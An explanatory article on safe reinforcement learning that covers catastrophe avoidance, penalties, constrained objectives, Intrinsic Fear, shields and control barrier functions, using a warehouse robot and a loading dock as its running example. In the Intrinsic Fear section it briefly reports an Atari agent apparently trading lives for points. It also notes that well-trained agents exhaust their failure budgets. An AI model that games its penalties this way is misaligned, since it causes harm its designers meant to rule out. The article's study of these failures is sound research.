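# Teaching an agent to avoid catastrophes it has never experienced

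## Why trial and error cannot teach an agent to avoid a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task without being shown the right answers. It tries actions, receives a numerical score as it goes, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Atari games and the board game Go, and they have tried it on robots, energy management and self-driving cars.

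A program that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes. This does no harm in a video game, where its character can die millions of times before the program plays well. But a car that learned to avoid pedestrians this way would have to hit some of them first. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the problem as how to make systems learn "without attempting to learn from catastrophes".

### Agents, rewards and a loading dock

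Suppose a company wants a robot to carry parcels around a warehouse. At one end of the building is a loading dock, a raised platform where lorries back up, and the robot must never drive off its edge.

The robot is an agent, meaning that it observes its surroundings, chooses actions, and learns to choose better ones. The state is what it observes at a given moment, which here covers its position, speed and load. Its actions include speeding up, braking and turning. After each action the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that the designers have tied to the task, such as a point for every parcel it delivers. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

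The agent tries to maximize the total of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. Many agents estimate Q(s, a), the total they can expect if they take action a in state s and act as well as possible afterwards. If the agent had the correct Q for every state and action, it could take the action with the highest Q each time. Its estimates start out wrong, and it corrects them as it acts.

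*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) briefly describes the standard way to do this, Q-learning. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′. It then computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it just received plus the best return it expects from s′, discounted by γ. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards that target.

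Q-learning is model-free, which means the agent learns how good each action is but not what the action does. A model-based agent also learns to predict the next state, so it can work through the consequences of an action before taking it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers define catastrophe in slightly different ways. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines it as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an action catastrophic if a human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, including on the first day of training. For example, the overseer might let a car that is learning to drive go too slowly, but not let it hit anyone. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the word for actions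 that are orders of magnitude worse than ordinary bad ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use it for any irreparable harm, which includes serious medical errors and crashed robotic vehicles as well as larger disasters.

These definitions differ slightly. The fall is arguably reparable, since the company could buy another robot, but it may still be unacceptable because someone could be standing below. For training, the important point is that even one catastrophe is unacceptable, including during a practice run.

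A danger state is one from which the agent can reach a catastrophe within a few steps. Lipton and colleagues, who introduced the term in this setting, point out that it only makes sense because the physical world limits how fast things can go wrong. For example, a car can't go from parked to underwater in one second. The designer has to choose how many steps to allow. When Lipton and colleagues set the number too low in their experiments, only states where the catastrophe was already inevitable counted as dangerous, so the warning came too late to help.

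Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if the agent can still avert it with the last action before it happens. In the tennis-like game Pong, they declared the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone, and a paddle at the edge of the zone can always move up. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames earlier. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied both kinds of catastrophe in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. In a small grid world, the agent steps onto lava from the neighbouring square, so a better last move would have saved it. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent jumps, and once it is in mid-air over the lava, no action can save it. Methods that prevented many catastrophes in the grid world did little in CoinRun, and Kenton, Filos and colleagues suspect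 that this difference is the reason.

At the loading dock, a slow robot a metre from the edge can still brake in time, but a fast one with a heavy load on a wet floor may already be several steps past the point where braking helps.

### The argument

In the simplest version of Q-learning, Q(s, a) changes only when the agent takes action a in state s. Until then, it keeps its initial value. A robot that has never driven off the dock has therefore learned nothing about doing so, and nothing in its estimates distinguishes the last metre of the platform from the rest of the floor. If the quickest way to the lorries runs along the edge, the reward for deliveries will draw the robot towards it.

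Saunders and colleagues state that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the consequences. A similar action can be enough because modern agents store Q in a neural network, which gives similar situations similar estimates. A fall from one dock can therefore lower the estimate for other docks too, but the robot still has to fall off at least one.

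An agent that learns by trial and error probably needs to experience a catastrophe more than once before it learns to avoid it. In a 2020 interview, *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said that such an agent would have to run people over a large number of times before it learned to stop. Each experience only partly corrects the agent's estimate of how bad the action is. Agents built on neural networks can also forget what they learned, a problem that arises when penalties are large.

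Exploration makes the problem worse. An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest might never find a better one, so designers make it experiment. In the most common method, ε-greedy, the agent chooses at random with a small probability ε. In Kenton and colleagues' grid world, ε never fell below 0.05, or one action in twenty, during training. Another method has the agent treat anything untried as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither method is designed to avoid danger, and that more sophisticated exploration could be even more harmful. A robot that moves at random may take a long time to drive off a platform, whereas one that plans to investigate the far end will drive straight there.

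Saunders and colleagues trained agents without an overseer on three Atari games, after defining one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. As expected, the agents caused many catastrophes, more than ten thousand per game. The Pong result is weaker evidence against trial and error, because the ordinary score gave the agent no reason to avoid the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, the score did give the agents a reason to avoid catastrophes, but they never became good enough at the games to learn to do so.

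Even methods designed for safety can require the agent to cause a catastrophe before it learns to avoid one. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a component that blocks any action the agent has already found to be catastrophic. This is an improvement because it aims to prevent repeated mistakes, but the agent still has to make each mistake once. The method also assumes that the list of catastrophic actions is short enough to store and that the agent can tell which action caused the catastrophe.

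A model-based agent might avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced by predicting it. Saunders and colleagues compare such agents to chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to. A robot that had learned how objects fall, perhaps from parcels slipping off a shelf, could work out what would happen if it went over the edge of the dock. But its model would have to be accurate where the robot has no data, and a model fitted only to flat floor might predict more flat floor.

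### Paradise or disaster

Plaut and colleagues write that "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster", and an agent that learns only by trying actions cannot predict which. Caution alone doesn't solve this. An agent that refused every untried action would never do anything, and one that accepted some of them would have no basis for choosing which.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a version of this worry in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal. In the strong form, this means that the agent eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached, in any environment a computer could in principle calculate. This is a modest standard, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the pit.

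The proof relies on a result called the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times, with poor results, and gives it up for good. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, and in which attempt n + 1 brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt does badly in that world. Since the agent must do well in every computable world, it can never stop trying any course of action available to it. Suppose each attempt at one of these has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

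So with probability 1 the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction, a condition Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning a sequence of actions that yields near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could be missing out on something enormous, but he thought it unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have jumped to find out.

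The theorem applies only to learners that insist on leaving no possibility unexplored. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with even odds that this step never comes. Trying the second action once at the outset is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the change never comes rises to 102/103, and further attempts aren't worth the lost reward. Stopping is sensible here, but it depends on the agent's initial odds, which somebody has to supply. With bad odds, the agent might give up too early or jump off the roof.

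### Why most learning theory misses the problem

These results are consistent with reinforcement learning's many mathematical guarantees, because most of those guarantees assume that the agent can recover from every error.

The assumption takes several forms. Much of the theory covers only ergodic environments, in which a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so it can escape any bad state. In other work, the agent returns to a starting point at the beginning of each attempt, or episode, as in a video game after the player dies. Plaut and colleagues note that in the standard model of online learning, where an agent makes a long series of decisions and learns from each, its actions have no permanent effect on the environment.

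The usual measure of success rests on the same assumption. Theorists count an algorithm's regret, the gap between its total reward and that of the best policy, and require the average regret per step to go to zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first hundred million passes this test. That is acceptable if a mistake means a late parcel, but not if it means a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which gives the probability of avoiding it throughout. If the probability is zero at any step, the whole product is zero.

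Simplifying assumptions are normal in theory, and many do little harm when false. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that algorithms that expect noise to follow a bell curve often do only slightly worse when it doesn't. They think the assumption that every mistake is recoverable is different, because an algorithm that relies on it ignores the possibility of unrecoverable failure. The assumption holds while a robot trains in a laboratory, where people can pick it up and put it back, but Plaut and colleagues expect that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations after it leaves.

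### Three substitutes for the experience

If the agent can't learn about the drop by falling, it has to learn about it some other way, and each alternative relies on an assumption to replace the evidence that falling would have provided.

People can give the agent the knowledge beforehand through a rule, a demonstration or a written description. This assumes that someone already knows the danger, which is often true. The warehouse staff, for example, know where the dock ends. Amodei and colleagues ask whether a person who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to pick the safer option.

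The agent can also fail repeatedly in a simulation, for example by driving off a simulated dock, and apply what it learns to the real one. This assumes that the simulator resembles reality in the respects that matter. Kenton and colleagues explicitly assume that their simulator captures the dangers, the goals and the way the world responds to actions. Saunders and colleagues doubt that this will hold for tasks that involve people, where safety matters most, because nobody can accurately simulate how humans will adapt to a machine.

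The agent can also learn from small accidents. The robot might roll off a kerb a few centimetres high and learn from the jolt to keep away from edges. This assumes that small failures resemble large ones closely enough for the agent to treat the dock as a higher kerb.

Amodei and colleagues make a similar three-way division in their survey of safe exploration, which also covers demonstrations, human oversight and ways of penalising risk. They describe a robot helicopter with a hard-coded manoeuvre that takes over near the ground, and say that such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. They recommend simulated exploration but expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary. Their nearest equivalent to small accidents is "bounded exploration", in which the agent experiments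 freely wherever even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, like a quadcopter flying high enough for someone to rescue it. This limits the damage while the agent learns, but learning from small accidents also requires that a bump on a kerb teach the robot something about a drop.

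## Stating what must not happen: penalties, limits and failure budgets

Whichever substitute the warehouse company chooses, a designer first has to turn "never drive off the dock" into something a training procedure can use. The four main options are to attach a negative reward to a fall, limit the average amount of harm, limit the probability of a fall, or require that no fall ever happens. These options differ in what they allow the finished robot to do, and even more in what they allow while it is still learning.

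### Penalties

A penalty, or negative reward, works only if it outweighs whatever the agent gains by taking the risk.

Suppose a shortcut past the dock edge gives the robot 1 extra unit of reward per trip but causes a fall once in 10,000 trips. A penalty of r for each fall lowers the robot's average reward by r/10,000 per trip, so r must exceed 10,000 to outweigh the shortcut's gain. With a smaller penalty, even a robot that had learned its task perfectly would keep taking the shortcut and keep falling.

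With a penalty of 20,000, the shortcut gains 1 unit per trip but loses an average of 2 to falls, so it is worse than the long route by 1. The robot would need many trips to discover this, because the shortcut comes out ahead on average in 9,999 of every 10,000 trips and loses 20,000 on the other. The standard deviation per trip is about 20,000 × √(1/10,000), or 200. Over n trips, the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) shrinks to 200/√n. A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it reaches two standard errors. For a difference of 1, that takes about 160,000 trips, during which the robot falls about 16 times.

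A bigger penalty widens the gap between the two routes, but also the spread of results. Even with an enormous penalty, the same test takes about 40,000 trips and four falls.

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) work out in general how large the accident penalty must be for a car learning to overtake. The car gets a reward between −1 and 1 for an ordinary trip and −r for an accident. If accidents happen with probability p, they change the average reward by only −pr. When that amount is negligible, the car may get a higher average reward by driving recklessly and completing more overtakes. Keeping the accident probability down to p therefore requires r to be much larger than 1/p. They suggest a p of one in a billion for driving, which puts the penalty far above a billion.

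They also prove that the variance of the reward is then roughly pr². (In the dock example, pr² is 40,000, the square of 200.) They train the car by policy gradient, a method that repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction estimated, from a sample of trips, to raise the average reward. If the reward varies enormously from trip to trip, so does the estimated direction. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the normal reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would then be just as hard to estimate. No such adjustment changes the fact that a learner needs about 1/p trips on average to see a single accident. They conclude that the safety requirement belongs outside the learned part of the system.

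During training, a penalty permits any number of catastrophes. It only affects the agent's estimates after one has happened.

Large penalties also make learning harder. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), a simulated car receives a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second, and a penalty of 4 for a lane change. At the top speed of 6 metres per second, the collision penalty is 36,500. The value of a situation therefore changes drastically close to a collision, and such a steep function is hard for a neural network to learn, so the system learns the collision risk separately from the ordinary penalties and rewards of driving.

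Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested penalties more fairly by trying several sizes. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. With a well-chosen penalty, a standard algorithm did about as well as their own more elaborate method. But the right size varied widely between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they raised the penalties for a drone learning to avoid obstacles, training became unstable.

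A designer can also change how the agent uses the rewards. Under a worst-case criterion, the agent rates each action by its worst possible outcome instead of its average one, so it judges the shortcut by the fall, however rare falls are. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reports that this tends to make agents far too pessimistic, giving up large gains to avoid events that may never occur. Other methods penalise the variance of the reward. According to the survey, these treat unexpectedly good results as just as risky as bad ones and can still underestimate rare disasters.

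### A limit on average harm

A penalty forces the designer to express a fall and a late parcel in the same currency. The alternative is to keep two accounts. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a cost c as well as a reward r at each step, and the designer sets a budget d for the cost. The problem is then to

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

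where E stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy. For the robot, c could be 1 when it drives off the dock and 0 otherwise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and describe this as one of the most popular. One reason is that the cost has the same form as the reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both.

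The standard way to solve the problem brings the penalty back, but lets the training procedure find its size. The procedure keeps a number λ, called the multiplier, and repeats two steps:

1. It improves the policy as usual, with r − λc as the reward.
2. It estimates the policy's expected cost J and changes λ to max(0, λ + η(J − d)), where η is a small step size.

λ, the weight on the cost, rises when the policy is over budget and falls, though never below zero, when it is under budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, given infinite data, this approach converges to the best policy within the budget.

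At the dock, λ might start at zero, and the robot would take the shortcut. As the robot kept falling, λ would rise until it passed 10,000 and the shortcut was no longer worth taking. The designer doesn't have to work out that number, but the robot has to fall repeatedly for the procedure to find it. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that practical algorithms estimate the cost from samples. A batch of a thousand trips would usually contain no falls, so the estimated cost would be zero and λ would decrease while the robot was still taking the shortcut.

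Even with more frequent violations, λ tends to overshoot. It keeps rising while the policy catches up, then keeps falling after the policy has become too cautious. Several recent papers try to damp this oscillation:

- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop, much like a thermostat, and adds a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Its tests were all in simulation.
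- *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the multiplier only once every several policy updates, so that the policy has time to settle.
- Augmented methods add a further penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect shortly before the policy reaches its limit. *CSPO* (2026) warns that in deep reinforcement learning this can itself make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate.

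None of this prevents violations during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards. It also describes constrained policy optimization, which accepts a change to the policy only if the change keeps the estimated cost within budget and is small enough for the estimate to remain reliable.

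Mestres and colleagues' method also chooses each policy change to respect the limit. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy stays close to the limit throughout training. How close depends on errors in the cost estimates, and part of that error shrinks as the agent gathers more trial runs per update. In the squatting task, their method was safer than both constrained policy optimization and a multiplier method, but they acknowledge that their experiments used fewer trial runs than the proof requires. The proof also concerns expected cost, so a policy that meets the limit can still fail on a particular run.

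If the shortcut earns more reward and an average limit allows some falls, the best policy takes the shortcut as often as the limit permits. A well-trained agent will therefore use up its failure budget.

### A limit on the probability of failure

People who write safety requirements often think in terms of probability, for example a limit on the chance that a robot hits anything during a ten-second run. The corresponding constraint is

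P(the agent enters a forbidden state at any step) ≤ δ,

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode. The designer sets δ directly and doesn't have to decide how bad one failure is compared with another.

This differs from a limit on average cost. If the cost counts the steps an agent spends in a forbidden zone, an agent that enters once and stays for a hundred steps accumulates a cost of 100, although it has failed in only one episode. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability. The reverse isn't true, so a designer who limits the average instead may rule out acceptable policies. A catastrophe that ends the episode, such as a fall from the dock, can happen only once, so the two numbers are the same.

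But they are the same only if the agent doesn't discount future costs. With γ at 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts for less than one per cent of a fall at the start, so an agent can fail late and still stay within a discounted budget. Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting could loosen the limit on the probability and how much to tighten the budget to compensate.

Wachi and colleagues say that the probability constraint is very hard to solve directly, so most researchers approximate it. Mestres and colleagues had the same difficulty in their experiments. Learning tended to stall when they told the agent only whether the whole run was safe, possibly because that signal carries so little information. They switched to a cost at each step that also rises as the robot approaches the boundary of the safe region. In an older approach, the agent learns the probability of ending in an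 error state and subtracts a multiple of it from the expected reward. García and Fernández object that the agent must visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate that probability.

During training, a probability limit permits failures in two ways. Early policies may exceed δ, just as they may exceed an average limit. Even if every policy stayed within δ, failures would add up, because δ applies to each episode and training can take millions of episodes.

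### No violations at all

The strictest option requires the cost at every step to stay below a threshold with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues list planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications that need it. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires such constraints to hold during training as well, so this is the only one of the four options that fits the definition of a catastrophe as something unacceptable even once.

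But some methods guarantee zero violations only for the finished policy. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state and makes the cost infinite once the budget runs out. Any policy with a finite expected cost must then stay within budget with probability 1. Computers can't train on infinite costs, so in practice the method uses a large finite one, which is usually, but not always, a good approximation. The agent can still break the constraint while it is learning the safe policy.

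To rule out violations from the first step, the designer has to make them impossible. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) does this for the speed at which a robot's joints can move. Each joint has a limit on how far its position command may change per step, and exceeding it can damage the motor. The network can output any number u, but the command changes by only R × u/√(1 + u²), where R is at most the joint's limit. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so even an untrained network can't exceed the limit. In tests on simulated robots, the method produced no violations and earned the highest rewards of the methods compared.

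This works because the limit applies to the command itself and the designer can read the limit off the manufacturer's data sheet. Whether a delivery robot falls off a dock also depends on its load, its brakes and how wet the floor is. To guarantee that it never falls, the designer needs to know in advance how those things affect where the robot ends up.

### Why agents forget catastrophes

So far, the difficulty has been teaching the agent that something is dangerous. The agent can also forget this after learning it, and the better it avoids the danger, the more likely it is to forget.

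An agent that stores its estimates in a neural network usually trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences. Suppose the robot falls a few times, receives its penalties and learns to stay away from the edge. New experiences from the warehouse aisles gradually replace the falls in the buffer. The network uses the same parameters for every situation, so each update from the aisles can also shift its estimates for the edge, and no new falls correct them. Eventually the estimates may favor going near the edge again. Lipton and colleagues point out that a large penalty doesn't prevent this, because it has no effect once the falls have left the buffer. Keeping every experience and sampling them all equally doesn't help much either, because the falls become an ever smaller share of the total. A table with a separate value for each state would avoid this problem, but it is impractical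 when there are very many states.

*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) demonstrates forgetting in a setting without catastrophes. An agent wanders at random but can't return to its starting point, while a network learns to predict what the agent observes. As training continues, the network's predictions for the starting point get worse because it no longer trains on observations from there. Saunders and colleagues also measured forgetting in Pong.

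A cost limit doesn't solve the problem by itself. The agent often estimates future costs with a neural network too, and that network can forget in the same way.

### Intrinsic Fear

In 2016, Lipton and colleagues proposed an early remedy called Intrinsic Fear. It adds a second network, the fear model, to a deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning agent that stores Q in a neural network. The fear model estimates the probability F(s) that s is a danger state. The designer doesn't have to describe the danger beforehand, but the system must be able to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened.

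Training works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a fear radius, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous.
2. When a catastrophe happens, the agent copies the states within that radius into a danger buffer. It puts the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer.
3. After every step, the fear model trains on a sample drawn half from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep every danger state permanently, so the examples never disappear.
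4. The Q-learning target becomes r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′). Here λ is the fear factor, a number that the designer fixes, unlike the multiplier above. The agent phases it in gradually because training is then more stable.

The agent therefore receives a penalty for approaching a catastrophe as well as for reaching one. The penalties continue long after its last accident because the fear model still trains on the old examples.

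This could make the agent too timid, so Lipton and colleagues calculate how much reward it could lose. They assume rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy for the original task visits danger states with probability at most ε. That policy loses at most λε to fear penalties on average. The best policy under the new target must do at least as well after penalties, and penalties can only lower its score, so its ordinary reward is at most λε below the original optimum. With a fear factor λ of 40 and an ε of one visit per thousand steps, the maximum loss is 0.04 per step.

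The bound limits lost reward but not the number of catastrophes. It is also weak when the agent must work near danger to perform well, like a robot that loads lorries at the edge of a dock.

Lipton and colleagues designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the forgetting. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes too far. To avoid falling, it only has to turn back near the top. An ordinary DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it ended up always moving right and kept falling. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every Intrinsic Fear agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

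In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top. A perfect policy would never drop the pole, but the ordinary DQN kept failing at a constant rate. Intrinsic Fear did far better, though only with a large enough radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model warned of danger only in the last five moves before the pole fell. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably helped the agent distinguish slight danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

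They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with Intrinsic Fear scored higher and died less often than the ordinary agent. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the one with Intrinsic Fear improved rapidly. But in Seaquest, the agent with Intrinsic Fear scored higher and died about as often as the ordinary one. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it was trading lives for points, which a fixed penalty allows whenever the points are worth more than the penalty.

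Lipton and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of keeping the ordinary DQN and replaying its catastrophes more often, but saw no improvement. This suggests that the agent also needs a warning in the states that lead up to a catastrophe.

Later work gives clearer support to the claim that agents forget catastrophes than to Intrinsic Fear as a remedy. The method's fixed fear factor has the weakness that Mestres and colleagues found in penalties generally, and Lipton and colleagues used 40 in Adventure Seeker but 0.5 in the Atari games. Multiplier methods avoid choosing that number by hand. The separate estimate of danger has lasted better. It resembles what researchers now call a safety critic, a learned estimate of the probability that an action will end in failure. In its original form, though, Intrinsic Fear gets its danger examples only from the agent's own catastrophes, so the delivery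 robot would have to fall off the dock before the danger buffer contained anything.

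## Giving the agent rules and safety filters before it starts

The warehouse company knows where its loading dock ends, so the robot shouldn't have to fall off to learn this. Engineers can write this knowledge into a safety filter, a component that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a catastrophe. The filter works from the first training step, when the agent's own estimates are still worthless. The agent can still explore by proposing random actions, because the filter replaces the dangerous ones before the robot carries them out.

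A rule that only forbids driving over the edge would stop a fast robot too late. The filter has to block the actions that make a fall unavoidable, and these can come several steps before the fall.

### Working backwards from the edge

Engineers can calculate which actions to block if they have a model of how the robot moves. Suppose they divide the platform into squares. At each step the robot can raise or lower its speed by one square per step, or keep it the same, up to a maximum of three. It then moves towards the edge at its new speed.

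The calculation starts with the states from which every available action causes an immediate fall. A robot on the last square at speed 2 can slow only to speed 1, and moving one square takes it over the edge. At speed 3 it can slow only to speed 2, so it falls even with one square left in front of it.

The next round marks a state as lost if every action from it leads to a fall or to a state that the first round marked as lost. At speed 3 with two squares left, the robot can brake to speed 2 and land on the last square. It is still on the platform, but the first round marked that position and speed as lost, so the earlier state is lost too. Another round marks no new states, so the calculation ends.

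| Speed | On the last square | 1 square left | 2 squares left | 3 squares left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | lost (round 1) | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | lost (round 1) | lost (round 1) | lost (round 2) | safe |

The filter blocks any action that leads to a lost state. For example, a robot at speed 2 with five squares left cannot accelerate, because it would then be at speed 3 with two squares left and would fall two steps later.

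On a real floor, the same action can have several outcomes, so Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the calculation as a game in which the environment always produces the worst outcome the model permits. If the model allows a moving robot to slide one square further than intended, the robot needs five free squares instead of three at speed 3. They call the resulting filter a shield and prove that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some possible world consistent with the model and everything seen so far.

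The model can be crude as long as it errs on the side of caution. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. The engineers know only that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve may close again.

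In another test, an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and a desktop computer calculated the shield in two seconds. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing when the experiment ended.

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the agent's choice afterwards. If it corrects the choice, the designer can punish the agent for proposing an unsafe action or credit the proposal with the reward earned by the safe action that replaced it. Crediting the proposal gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Punishment doesn't guarantee that they disappear from the final policy either, so in both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

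### Control barrier functions

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers can't list every state. They can instead use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that an action has to meet, which in its usual simple form is

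dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of shrinking approaches zero too, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the condition. If the proposal already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

For the delivery robot, h should measure the distance it has to spare. At 1.5 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 1.125 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to take effect, it first travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres. The filter must act before the robot is 1.425 metres from the edge. If the filter waited until 1.3 metres, the robot would go over at 0.5 m/s.

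For a robot at distance d and speed v, this gives

h = d − v²/(2b) − vτ,

where b is the braking deceleration and τ the delay. The speed has to appear in the formula because the robot can't change it instantly. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, note that functions based on distance alone become inadequate for systems with limited control over their own motion.

When the robot is two metres from the edge and moving at 1.5 m/s, it has 0.575 metres to spare, which is the value of h. If α is 1 per second, h may shrink by at most 0.575 metres per second. At a steady speed it would shrink by 1.5 metres per second, so the filter makes the robot brake at about 0.54 m/s². With α at 10, the filter would not intervene until the robot was about 1.58 metres from the edge.

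*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a filter of this kind on a physical robot that drives among pedestrians. The filter can change the robot's speed only through limited acceleration, and it uses an α of 2.8. At the dock, a filter with the same α would start to slow the robot just under two metres from the edge.

Engineers usually tune α by hand, and the right value depends on the surroundings. Ma and colleagues tuned a filter so that a simulated vehicle took a short, smooth path around one obstacle, but the vehicle made a large detour around a different obstacle with the same setting. They warn that a setting that works in one place can also break the safety limit in another.

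### Training without a single violation

Finding h is harder. For the dock, a line of school physics is enough, but few machines are that simple. Engineers can extend the backward calculation to continuous systems, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six state dimensions. Beyond that, researchers train a neural network to approximate the result. Some train it on human labels or on the agent's own mistakes, but the methods in this section start from a written definition of the forbidden states.

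Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, made an early attempt to train an agent with no violations at all. Their method, CRABS, starts with a list of unsafe states and a policy that is safe but earns almost nothing. It also relies on a calibrated model, one that predicts a range of next states and always includes the true one. The agent doesn't have this model at the outset but learns it from safe experience, by repeating four steps:

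1. It collects data with a slightly randomised version of its current policy. Before each move it samples several actions and takes one that h permits. If h permits none of them, it takes the action of the current policy, which h has already certified.
2. It fits several neural networks to the data, each predicting the next state. Where the networks disagree, the model is uncertain.
3. It trains h to be positive at the starting state, negative at every listed unsafe state, and never to pass from non-negative to negative under the current policy, whichever network's prediction is right. To do this it searches for states that break the last requirement and trains on those.
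4. It improves the policy's reward, subject to h still certifying the policy.

The designer only has to list the unsafe states themselves. Training h is meant to find the states from which the agent can no longer avoid an unsafe one, like the lost squares in the table. At first, h certifies only a small region around the starting policy. As the agent gathers data near the border of that region, the model improves there and the region grows. The model therefore never has to predict far from what the agent has already seen, which partly addresses the worry that a model fitted to flat floor would predict more flat floor.

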